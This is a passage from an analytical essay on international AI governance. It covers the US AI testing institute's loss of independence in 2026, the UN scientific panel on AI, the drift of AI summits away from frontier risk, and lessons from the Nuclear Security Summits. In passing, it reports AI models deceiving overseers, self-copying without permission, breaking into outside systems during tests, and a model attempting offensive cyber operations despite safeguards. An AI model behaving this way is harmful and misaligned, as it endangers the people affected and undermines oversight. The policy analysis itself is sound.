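This is good evidence for the steadiness claim. The institute did more testing, with more companies, under an administration whose vice president had dismissed worries about AI safety. But it also had political support. Lutnick had made it the industry's main point of contact in government, and the AI Action Plan had assigned it specific tasks. That support weakened once the White House wanted to manage frontier AI itself.

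The first sign came in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the institute. He was removed after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed him, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic.

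In May, the institute deleted its announcement of the three new agreements within days of posting it. Sources told CNN that the White House had requested the deletion because the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order. The deletion did not cancel the agreements, but the institute's site no longer showed which companies had promised access.

Executive Order 14409 followed in June and put three other agencies in charge of the new testing process. One of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was in poor condition to take on the work and hardly offered it more stability. The administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

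The instruction to stop publishing came that same month. It applied while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director took over as acting head and still held both jobs in November.

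By then, officials had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in the article that ABC News carried. Some critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring the institute more prominence and money.

Despite the halt in publishing, the American and British institutes released a preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials evidently made an exception for this report on a Chinese competitor.

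The institute kept working while the White House cared little about frontier AI, partly because that low priority protected it. It lost much of its freedom once officials saw the subject as urgent, which suggests that hostility may not be the main danger to technical bodies.

Britain's experience also suggests that distance from ministers matters less than their support. The AI Security Institute is part of a government ministry, so it has little formal independence. But a Conservative government founded it and a Labour government kept it. It also has far more money than the American institute, which is part of a respected standards agency.

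### A UN panel that makes no recommendations

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members include scientists from the United States and China. The panel works under a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate," according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026), which the members wrote in about six weeks.

Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the report on July 1, 2026. A reporter asked why it did not recommend an international body to check models before release. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Bengio replied that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it stayed out of policy.

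The United States had nonetheless opposed the panel's appointment in February, calling it an overreach by the UN. It objected to the UN having any role, so scientific restraint could not have resolved the objection.

The panel leaves policy to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. This division gives experts some protection, but it depends on the dialogue continuing to meet. Participants in a July discussion that Brookings summarized pointed out that the panel has a three-year remit, while the General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session of the dialogue.

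Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers cannot check whether anyone has captured the panel, though they do not allege that anyone has. The panel's preliminary report names its funders, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder with roots in technology wealth. It does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions, and it contains no declarations of the members' own interests.

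They also found that the panel warns against relying on developers' own safety assessments but bases many claims about AI capabilities on evidence from developers or groups close to them. Some of this is hard to avoid because companies hold most of the data on their own models, but the panel could still explain how it corrects for the bias.

The panel's independence was controversial from the start. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that those countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel. Wealthier countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies out, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

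Because governments could not agree on detailed rules, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the AI panel's procedures themselves. At the UN's climate panel, member governments set the rules on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. The AI panel's experts have more freedom, but they must also decide how to regulate their own conduct.

Even the location of the panel's staff is contentious. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. Tucker and colleagues report that the secretariat is in that office anyway, and they want a firewall between the office and the panel because the office has its own policy goals. They also propose pooled funding, public declarations of interests, and a committee that can require members to step aside when they have a conflict of interest.

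Outsiders can't easily see where the members disagree. Ressa described the report as the minimum all 40 members could agree on, and took this as a reason to trust it. Tucker and colleagues consider it a fault to smooth over disagreements, since the panel's mandate includes recording them. A minister who reads only what all the members accepted cannot tell whether two of them or 35 supported a more alarming claim.

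A report's wording can also have political effects, even if the report makes no recommendations. The co-chairs' introductory letter states that humans "do not control these systems." Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects that this wording hides the people who build and sell the systems. Governments without their own AI researchers may adopt the panel's framing, and if they see AI as beyond control, they may be slower to hold companies liable.

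### Unelected experts

These complaints belong to an older argument about whether experts should make public decisions at all. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied the private bodies that write international accounting rules and product standards. Governments had given these bodies much work that looked technical, but a standard creates winners and losers because a company that already complies saves money while its rivals have to redesign their products.

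Büthe and Mattli found that success depended on more than expertise. Companies did better if they heard about proposals early and had a national organization that could represent them effectively. In product standards, European firms had an advantage because each country typically had one main body that dealt with the international one, while American firms had to work through many competing organizations.

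Something similar could happen with AI tests. A developer with staff on every drafting committee can argue for the test its models already pass, while a consumer group with two employees cannot read every draft. The Network's first exercise showed that even the instructions for a reading test can move a model above or below a legal threshold.

American testers also depend on the companies' goodwill for early access, and they recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies do. According to ABC News, OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American institute more money and support. Businesses don't usually lobby for their own inspectors, and the public could reasonably wonder how tough the institute will be, even if OpenAI sincerely wants competent oversight.

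Democratic accountability is the harder part of the objection. Voters elected Trump, but they cannot remove a NIST evaluator or a member of the UN panel. If an elected president wants government scientists to study Chinese models first, the scientists arguably have no right to refuse, because the president is carrying out the policy voters chose, even if critics call it political interference.

A good reply is that elected officials can properly decide which dangers the government should study and what to do about them, but if they hide the results, voters lose information they need to judge those officials. Although an elected administration gave the order to stop publishing, the order made American AI policy less accountable to the public.

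The White House's own testing framework has the same defect. Officials finished it in August 2026 but planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. There are good reasons to withhold a test that would teach someone how to make a weapon, but they do not obviously extend to the general rules for deciding which models to test.

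Defenders can also point out that a body with no power to compel anyone needs less democratic consent than a regulator. If the institute publishes a poor evaluation, the developer can dispute it and other researchers can repeat the test. This defense weakens once a law attaches penalties to a score. Legislators should then set the threshold themselves and leave specialists to measure whether a model exceeds it.

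Without government specialists, companies would probably do the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still depend on evaluations by the developers or by outside firms that the developers choose. Those evaluators are no more accountable to voters than NIST's, and they have a stronger financial reason to be lenient. Industry also influences government institutes, but the disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules that Tucker and colleagues propose would reduce that influence without giving politicians control over findings.

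### Concern in both parties

By 2026, members of both American parties were defending the institute. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote that the country's ability to evaluate frontier AI would "only become more critical," and cited the institute's published report on DeepSeek. He sent copies to the White House chief of staff, the director of the National Security Agency and several Cabinet members. In August, Democratic Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick why the institute had lost two directors and why officials had blocked its reports.

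Other Republicans had already shown that they would not always defend AI companies. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In the fall of 2026, Trump, whose administration had removed "safety" from the institute's name, asked AI companies to sign a safety accord and formed a task force to coordinate federal AI policy.

Two letters from legislators are limited evidence of agreement, and both were largely about China. Khanna's main complaint was that the institute had stopped publishing findings on propaganda in Chinese models, a subject the Trump administration itself had told it to study. Democrats and Republicans may agree on testing a foreign rival's models but divide again when the same testers criticize an American company or look for racial bias.

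Still, the original reason for shielding AI testing has weakened. In early 2025, the institute's supporters had to worry that a president would close it because its name sounded like a Democratic project. In 2026, the threat came from officials who accepted that AI was dangerous and wanted to control the testing. A bland name and a refusal to recommend policy don't protect the institute from a takeover by those officials.

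The institute lacked the legal protection it needed. No statute defines its duties, so the administration could reassign them without asking Congress, and no rule required the institute to publish its findings. Khanna asked Lutnick for an explanation by September 1. Two months after that deadline, the Associated Press found that the institute still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing its research.

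## What happens to the work when leaders' attention moves on

The American institute that tests AI models lost much of its freedom in 2026 because the White House had become more interested in its subject. Supporters of technical venues usually worry instead that leaders will lose interest and the money and staff will go elsewhere. Fading interest can affect leader-level venues too, since presidents can keep attending AI summits long after they stop discussing the dangers of frontier AI there.

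### The issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) gives the standard account of how interest in a problem fades. It describes an *issue-attention cycle* with five stages. At first, only some experts and interest groups are worried. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and politicians promise to solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from arrangements that contribute to the problem. Interest then declines, usually as a newer issue replaces the old one. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

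Downs wrote about the American public and domestic problems, so applying his cycle to heads of government at a summit is a stretch, but the third stage fits well. A leader can express concern about AI without losing support, but a limit on training runs would anger companies, investors and many people who like the products.

Downs also thought that conditions were usually much worse before the public noticed a problem than afterward, which fits AI badly. Frontier AI becomes more capable every year, so the danger may be greatest after interest has faded. A lull in attention would then do more harm than it did in Downs's examples, though it would also be more likely to end with a new incident.

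Downs expected agencies and programs created during the enthusiastic stage to survive almost always. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. The example turned out to be a poor one, because Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. But Head Start, a preschool program the office had launched, moved to another department and outlived them both.

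*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the theory on the US government. It recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organization. In policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, this activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Some of the later activity was closing agencies, but the government also tended to create more agencies after a peak than before.

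The most common event after a peak was what Peters and Hogwood call succession, in which the government replaces one organization with another that deals with similar problems. The AI institutes that changed their names fit this pattern, so their survival is roughly what the theory predicts and doesn't show that technical bodies are unusually durable.

A summit series can lose its focus even if leaders stay interested. Each host wants its own theme, and Velasco and colleagues found that the main focus of each AI summit largely followed the host country's priorities. New guests also bring new topics. Suppose a summit has 12 hours of discussion. If 29 delegations discuss one theme, each can speak for about 25 minutes. If 89 delegations discuss seven themes, each has little more than a minute per theme. No real summit divides its time so evenly, but adding both guests and themes quickly reduces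 the time each delegation has for each theme.

Governments also want different things from an AI meeting than other participants do. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance received more than 1,500 written submissions before it first met in July 2026. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. A host that invites many more governments should expect the agenda to shift toward access to AI.

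### From one theme to seven

The AI summits have broadened in this way. The table shows how many themes each one had, who backed its final text and how often "frontier" appears in that text.

| Summit | Themes | Backers of the final text | Uses of "frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1 | 28 countries and the EU | 8 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 3 | 10 countries and the EU | 2 |
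| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 3 | 27 countries and the EU | 13 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 5 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 0 |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 7 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 |

The word counts cover the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Seoul texts from Australia's Department of Industry, the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Before the Paris summit, Velasco listed its five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust and global governance, with safety as one part of trust.

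The Paris and Delhi texts contain little about the dangers of advanced AI, with or without the word "frontier." About 70 of the roughly 750 words in the Paris statement are about trust and safety, and nearly half of those praise the earlier summits. The Delhi declaration's section on "secure and trusted AI" favors technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety."

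Adding themes to a summit doesn't have to crowd out frontier AI, at least while lower-ranking participants have their own session and write their own text. Seoul had three times as many themes as Bletchley, but its ministers wrote about frontier risks in more detail than the Bletchley signatories had. They described specific abilities that could make a model severely dangerous, such as helping someone build a chemical weapon, deceiving its overseers or copying itself without permission. The leaders' declaration from the day before contains nothing so specific.

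The ministers had no way to make the next host continue their work. They planned to identify thresholds, the levels of risk at which a frontier model would be too dangerous without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. Officials may have continued the work privately, but their countries have not published a joint proposal. Meanwhile, each AI company set its own thresholds.

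Broadening did bring in more countries. Three times as many governments backed the Delhi declaration as the Bletchley one, including the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. They could sign easily because the declaration required so little of them. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, mostly to describe platforms and principles that the signatories "take note" of.

France wanted the Paris summit to be broad. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from the British defense think tank RUSI, the hosts presented it as AI's equivalent of the annual UN climate conferences. Those conferences are huge and cover dozens of topics, but they serve a treaty whose parties have agreed to meet and negotiate. The AI summits have no treaty, and in July 2026 Velasco and colleagues reported that the series still relied on an ad hoc secretariat and agendas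 driven by the host.

Leaders still gave AI plenty of their time, but they spent less of it on AI's dangers. Brookings described the Delhi summit as more of a trade show than a policy conference, although participants still discussed safety there. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington favoring a pro-growth approach to AI. The next month the president of Rwanda helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together heads of state, UN officials and technology executives. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

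### Évian

The G7 summit in Évian, France, on June 15–17, 2026, seemed likely to reverse this trend. *G7 France*, a book prepared for the summit, predicted that leaders would focus on improving AI safety and establishing strong international governance. On the last day, the leaders had lunch with AI executives, including the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

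The nine leaders' texts from the G7's Evian summit did not mention the Hiroshima Process, the G7's own program on advanced AI, as Brookings noted. Less than three weeks earlier, the G7's digital ministers had praised an updated version of the reporting framework that AI companies use under the process. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance*, counted 61 mentions of institutions in the leaders' texts, including the International Maritime Organization and the European Ports Alliance.

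Kirton, who studies the G7 at the University of Toronto, also counted 182 commitments. Critical minerals had the most, with 35. None of the nine texts was about AI in general. The closest, a call for a safer digital space for minors, had 14 commitments.

Frontier AI did appear elsewhere. In one statement, leaders said its risks required financial regulators, banks and technology companies to coordinate and share information, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to examine the matter. These officials have real powers, but the assignment covered only the financial sector.

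Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) reports that France designed the agenda to avoid every subject on which the United States would not engage or would take a position that the others could not accept. These subjects included climate change and broad governance of digital technology, so boredom doesn't explain the summit's narrow result. Macron had also moved the date to avoid a clash with President Trump's birthday celebrations. A meeting of leaders gets its authority from the people who attend, which gives the most reluctant of them a veto over what the others discuss.

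Recent events had also drawn attention to the supply of AI models. The week before the summit, the Trump administration had barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, citing an unspecified national security concern. Chan reports that the company had to suspend access for all its customers. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney responded that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI." iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that leaders worked on a scheme for "trusted partners." A government that has just seen the United States cut off its access to a model has an urgent reason to discuss supply, and may postpone discussing the model's dangers.

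### The Nuclear Security Summits

The Nuclear Security Summits are the best guide to what happens when leaders stop meeting. President Barack Obama started them to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Obama had said the 2016 summit would be the last.

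In both these summits and the AI series, one leader invited a selection of countries to discuss a rare but catastrophic danger, the host changed between meetings, promises were voluntary, and specialist bodies did the detailed work. The nuclear series also has a definite end, so we can compare the years before and after it. The G20's Financial Stability Board, which outlasted the panic of 2008, is a weaker comparison because its members already had legal power over banks.

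The nuclear summits stayed much narrower than the AI ones. Participation rose only from 47 countries to 53. The Seoul summit added two topics close to the original subject: the protection of radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals, and, after the Fukushima accident, the overlap between nuclear safety and security.

Organizers asked leaders to bring specific national pledges, which diplomats nicknamed "house gifts." In 2010, Ukraine promised to give up all of its highly enriched uranium, and shipped out the last of it shortly before the 2012 summit. Groups of countries also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets." In 2014, for example, 35 governments promised to build International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidelines into their national rules.

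Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, Ukraine's pledge named an action and a date, and other governments could check whether the uranium had left. The pledge was also harder to reverse, since a country that has shipped out its uranium can't easily get it back.

At the last summit, Obama said that countries had removed or secured all such material at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. It came to more than 3.8 tons, enough for over 150 nuclear weapons. He also said that governments had carried out about three-quarters of their roughly 260 commitments.

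Governments reported on their own progress, so the figure of three-quarters may be too high. The removals also can't all be credited to the summits, because a US program had been collecting this material from civilian sites abroad since 2004. The 3.8 tons came to about 0.2 percent of the roughly 1,800 tons of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium that the world still had. Most of the rest was in military programs, which the summits hardly addressed.

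Before they stopped meeting, leaders adopted five action plans. Each gave tasks to an existing body: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol, and two coalitions of governments, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. Dozens of governments also set up a contact group so that their officials would keep meeting.

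The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, has tracked results since 2012 in its Nuclear Security Index. The index counts the countries that hold at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material and scores how well they protect it.

| Edition of the index | Countries with weapons-usable material |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 32 |
| 2014 | 25 |
| 2016 | 24 |
| 2018 | 22 |
| 2020 | 22 |
| 2023 | 22 |

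The scores for protection followed a similar path. The 2020 edition, *Losing Focus in a Disordered World*, reported that progress had slowed significantly over the previous two years. The 2023 edition found that conditions were getting worse in dozens of countries and areas, for the first time since the index began.

The slowdown is hard to blame on the end of the summits because it began earlier. Seven of the ten countries that dropped off the list did so between the index's first two editions, and the index already showed slower progress in early 2016, before the last summit met. The easiest removals probably came first, and the countries that remained, such as nuclear powers, had stronger reasons to keep their material. The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine also disrupted the later years.

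Work that governments had already arranged went ahead without any summit. China took back highly enriched uranium from research reactors in Ghana in 2017 and in Nigeria in 2018, with American help. The IAEA also kept training guards and advising governments. But technical bodies did not produce another round of national pledges like those of 2010 and 2012, and the action plans did not enable them to ask presidents for one.

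A technical format also failed to protect cooperation from war. The United States and Russia led the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism together, and its members suspended its work in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. The leader-level summits had not protected cooperation either. Russia ended most of its nuclear security work with the United States in late 2014, while the summits were still being held, and did not attend the last one.

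If the AI summits ended the same way, they would probably leave less behind. The IAEA was more than 50 years old when the nuclear summits began, and a binding treaty already covered the protection of nuclear material. The Network was only founded in 2024, and its members have no treaty to apply. Nuclear material is physical and hard to make, so once it leaves a country, that part of the job is finished. An AI institute has to start again with every new model, and a model's weights can be copied. Few people were making money from old research reactors, whereas a pledge to hold back a frontier model could cost a company billions of dollars.

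### Scoring promises

Research groups at the University of Toronto check whether members of the G7 and G20 keep the promises in their leaders' texts. They pick a selection of commitments from each summit and give every member a score for each one. A member gets +1 for keeping the promise, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The groups then average the scores and convert the mean, m, into a percentage:

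compliance = (m + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose five of seven members keep a promise, one partly keeps it and one ignores it. The mean is (5 + 0 − 1) ÷ 7, or about 0.57, and the compliance score is about 79 percent.

This percentage averages how fully each member kept the promise, so it differs from the share of members that kept it, which here would be 71 percent. A score of 50 percent could mean that half the members did everything they promised and half did nothing, or that all of them did part of it.

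The same formula can score AI promises. The 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A month after that deadline, 12 had done so. If those 12 get +1 and the other eight get −1, the mean is 0.2 and the score is 60 percent. A company that later weakened its framework would keep its +1, because the promise was only to publish one.

Promises that are easy to keep get high scores. Chatham House quotes the Évian leaders as asking finance ministers and central bank governors to "discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, and a member could earn full marks for that by sending someone to a meeting. Summits also don't lose points on subjects they leave out, so a perfect score for Évian would not be evidence about the Hiroshima Process.

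Counting promises has the same weakness. Kirton called Évian a "strong performance," partly because its 182 commitments were well above the average of 151 for earlier G7 summits. Chatham House judged that the summit fell well short of what the world needs. Both can be right, since Kirton measured what leaders agreed to and Chatham House looked at what they avoided.

Even for a demanding promise, a high score shows only that members acted consistently with it. They might have done the same without the promise. A country that already kept humans in control of its nuclear weapons would get +1 for promising to do so and then carrying on as before. To show that the summit changed what members did, researchers would need to compare members' conduct before and after the promise, or compare members with similar countries that never made it.

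### Money, staff and access

Technical bodies do not seem to depend on leaders' attention to AI safety, since they did not shrink after the Paris summit. Britain's institute grew. The American one tested models from more companies on the same budget, so its funding fell relative to its workload. Developers continued to give both institutes access to new models.

The Network was in a weaker position and has published no joint test since the July 2025 exercise that the United States skipped. Multilateral work may suffer more than national work when leaders lose interest. An institute with its own budget can continue until someone stops it, while a joint exercise needs several governments to volunteer staff at the same time.

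The American institute suffered its worst losses only after the White House began paying more attention to frontier AI, so its case doesn't support a simple rule that technical bodies do better when leaders pay attention.

Events explain the return of attention better than forums do. In February 2026, 87 countries endorsed a declaration in Delhi that did not mention risk. No AI summit met between then and October, but AI models broke into outside systems during tests. On October 20, the G7's digital ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier AI. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says the chair's statement named unintended behavior that could lead to a loss of control, as well as misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

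The ministers were also following up on Évian, where leaders had discussed sharing information about AI incidents, so leader-level meetings may have helped put the subject on the ministers' agenda. But the leaders at Évian had met just after the Anthropic ban, and the same governments had been attending AI summits for more than two years without this urgency.

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, offers a theory that fits this sequence. In Kingdon's account, specialists develop solutions long before politicians want them, and when an event creates an opening, politicians take up whatever is ready. In October the chair's statement recommended building on existing work and named the Network, international standards bodies, an OECD working group and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Ministers could cite these because people had maintained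 them while leaders were talking about other things.

The Hiroshima framework had also grown since leaders left it out at Évian. 春夏冬 reports that 31 organizations had published answers to the new questionnaire by October 2, 2026, up from 19 when the first answers appeared in April 2025. However, more than 50 had promised to respond.

The ministers also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work when a serious frontier AI development affects several fields. That work is currently split among separate channels for digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and foreign ministries. The statement listed the group only as an option.

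## Arrangements that connect leaders to technical bodies

In October 2026, the G7's digital ministers could build on work that specialists had kept going, but nobody had planned for it to reach them then. Under a planned arrangement, leaders would first give a technical body a mandate, money and a deadline. Specialists would do the work and report by that date. Leaders would then decide what measurement cannot settle, such as how much danger to accept.

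### Bank capital, and four ways to fail

The G20 successfully linked leaders to a technical body after the 2008 financial crisis. At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, leaders called for international rules, to be developed by the end of 2010, requiring banks to hold more and better capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first). The Basel Committee of bank supervisors worked out the ratios, and leaders endorsed the result in Seoul in November 2010. National authorities then had to write the rules into their own law. The United States and the EU began applying them in January 2014, a year behind schedule.

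The leaders set a deadline and provided political cover against banks lobbying for weaker rules. They did not need to know which kinds of shares should count as capital.

AI mandates have failed in several ways. One is that leaders can assign work without funding it, as when the American institute's workload grew but its budget did not.

Some expert reports, such as the International AI Safety Report, do not require a response from anyone. Under British climate law, by contrast, an independent committee reports to Parliament every year on the country's progress in cutting emissions, and the government must respond by October 15. Ministers may reject the committee's advice, but they have to do so publicly.

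A minister can block a finding, as American officials did when they told their institute to stop publishing. A mandate could let specialists publish without permission, except for details that would help someone build a weapon. The protection would be stronger in a statute than in a minister's letter, which the next minister can withdraw.

In a summit series, the next host can drop a subject. Ministers in Seoul had planned risk thresholds, but the French hosts dropped the subject at the Paris summit. The Seoul ministers also wanted the safety institutes to develop testing guidelines that would work across borders, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The institutes continued that work, probably because they had their own staff and did not need the French hosts to put it on an agenda. Their first guide, though, did not come out until 26 months after Seoul.

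### The Oxford Martin proposal

In a 2025 memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco and colleagues propose splitting each AI summit into two tracks, mainly to stop hosts from dropping subjects. Track 1 would cover only the governance of advanced AI, and Track 2 would cover uses of AI in the public interest, such as scientific discovery.

Track 1 would have a fixed core of members, chosen for their AI capabilities, their concentration of experts, their regulations or their legal authority over leading developers. The memo lists the EU and 15 countries as possible members, including the United States, China, Britain, India and smaller countries such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. The host could invite many more countries to Track 2.

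This would let a host hold a large, popular summit without giving 89 delegations a say in the text on frontier AI. Velasco and colleagues recommend concentrating any political declaration on Track 1. Countries outside it could reasonably complain that a small group was making decisions about a technology that affects them too. The memo concedes that the smaller group would have less legitimacy.

A core team would stay from one summit to the next and work alongside people the host appointed. It would keep records and give each new host some institutional memory. Velasco and colleagues preferred this to a full secretariat, which would take money and long negotiations to set up. Housing a secretariat in an existing organization could also cause mistrust, since China, for instance, does not belong to the OECD.

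Successive hosts would also plan together, on the model of the Council of the EU, where three consecutive presidencies agree on a shared 18-month program. AI summits happen about once a year, so 18 months would cover at most two of them, and the memo proposes a roadmap lasting several years. A committee of Track 1 members would update it with advice from experts. If South Korea, France and India had worked this way, France would have had to argue with the other two hosts before abandoning the thresholds.

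The last arrangement is a technical-ministerial meeting between annual summits. Officials and specialists would discuss new research, check whether governments had kept earlier promises and prepare material for the leaders. If leaders asked for a common test in February, the meeting in September could settle most disputes over the draft and reduce the rest to two or three clear choices for the leaders the following February. Without such a meeting, leaders might first learn of the disagreements at the summit, or their officials might hide them behind vague wording.

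The proposal's one large weakness is that hosts would keep final authority over what their summit produced, so a determined host could still leave out whatever the committee had planned. Velasco and colleagues allowed this because they thought the loose format had attracted leaders partly by letting each host shape the event around national priorities. If a permanent committee wrote the agenda, a president might lose interest in hosting. The main trade-off in any such design is that protecting specialists' work from leaders also gives leaders less reason to attend.

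### What had changed by July 2026

In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues reported that the series was still run informally, and they again argued for all four parts of their plan.

The clearest progress was in choosing hosts early. The 2025 memo asked for two years' notice, and the Delhi summit in February 2026 announced hosts through 2028. The United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, will also co-chair the 2027 summit in Geneva with Switzerland, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*. That links two hosts, but the memo wanted three. Under the memo, only Track 1 members would have been eligible to host. Switzerland was not on its list of likely members, but suits its preference for neutral venues.

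Host countries continued to set the summit agendas. India's stated goal for Delhi was to shift the conversation toward "demonstrable impact," according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Outside groups have taken on a little of the work that a core team might do. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI promised regular calls from spring 2026 to align its experts' work with the aims of the 2027 summit, but it cannot make governments explain why they missed a commitment.

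### Tying summits to the institutes

Velasco had earlier suggested a closer connection, with the summits serving as a coordination hub for the safety institutes. Governments could use them to agree on a shared research agenda, exchange data and develop common tests. Later they might plan a rapid response to emerging risks or align their safety certification processes more closely. Working groups would continue from one summit to the next, so they would not have to start over when the host changed.

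In this version, specialists largely choose the questions, and leaders mostly decide whether to fund the answers and act on them. The institutes know which tests are feasible, so leaders would be less likely to demand something impossible. But if specialists choose all the questions, they may stick to those they can answer comfortably, as the Network has done so far by leaving the hardest subjects out of its first guide.

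Velasco also wanted to keep companies and civil society closely involved, for example through equal representation on planning committees and working groups, while governments kept the final decision. Velasco argued that the companies' Seoul commitments could not have been made in a forum built for states, such as the G7 or G20. The White House Accord has since shown that a single government can collect similar promises, at least from domestic companies. Companies on a planning committee would bring knowledge that officials lack, but they would also bring a risk of the industry influence that Büthe and Mattli found in product standards.

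### The leaders' call of September 2026

On September 21, 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched an appeal at the United Nations. Its text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, is softer than the news coverage, which made it sound like a demand for law. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described leaders urging "binding safety measures." The appeal divides the work among three groups.

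The signatories ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Only a government can legally require a company to run these tests, and the signatories do not promise to pass such laws. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold.

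Under this plan, specialists would have to run the tests, write the standards and define the thresholds. Leaders would have to create the institution and decide what to do when it called them together. The text is incomplete as a mandate because it has no deadline or budget and does not name anyone to write a first draft, but officials in the signatory governments can see from it which direction their leaders favor.

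Twenty-two people from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including three foreign ministers. No one signed from the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea or India. Only five of the Network's ten members had a signatory. The United States and Britain, which run the two best-known testing institutes, had therefore not endorsed the call for independent testing. The text remained open to other signatories.

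The absence of the United States and China matters most, because those two countries have the leading developers. Both had endorsed the voluntary Delhi declaration in February, as DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) noted. The day after the September call, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Three days later, his administration announced the incident channel with China, so Washington seems to object to international institutions rather than to all cooperation. The signatories still have some power. The president of the European Commission signed, and the EU can restrict which models companies sell to its roughly 450 million people.

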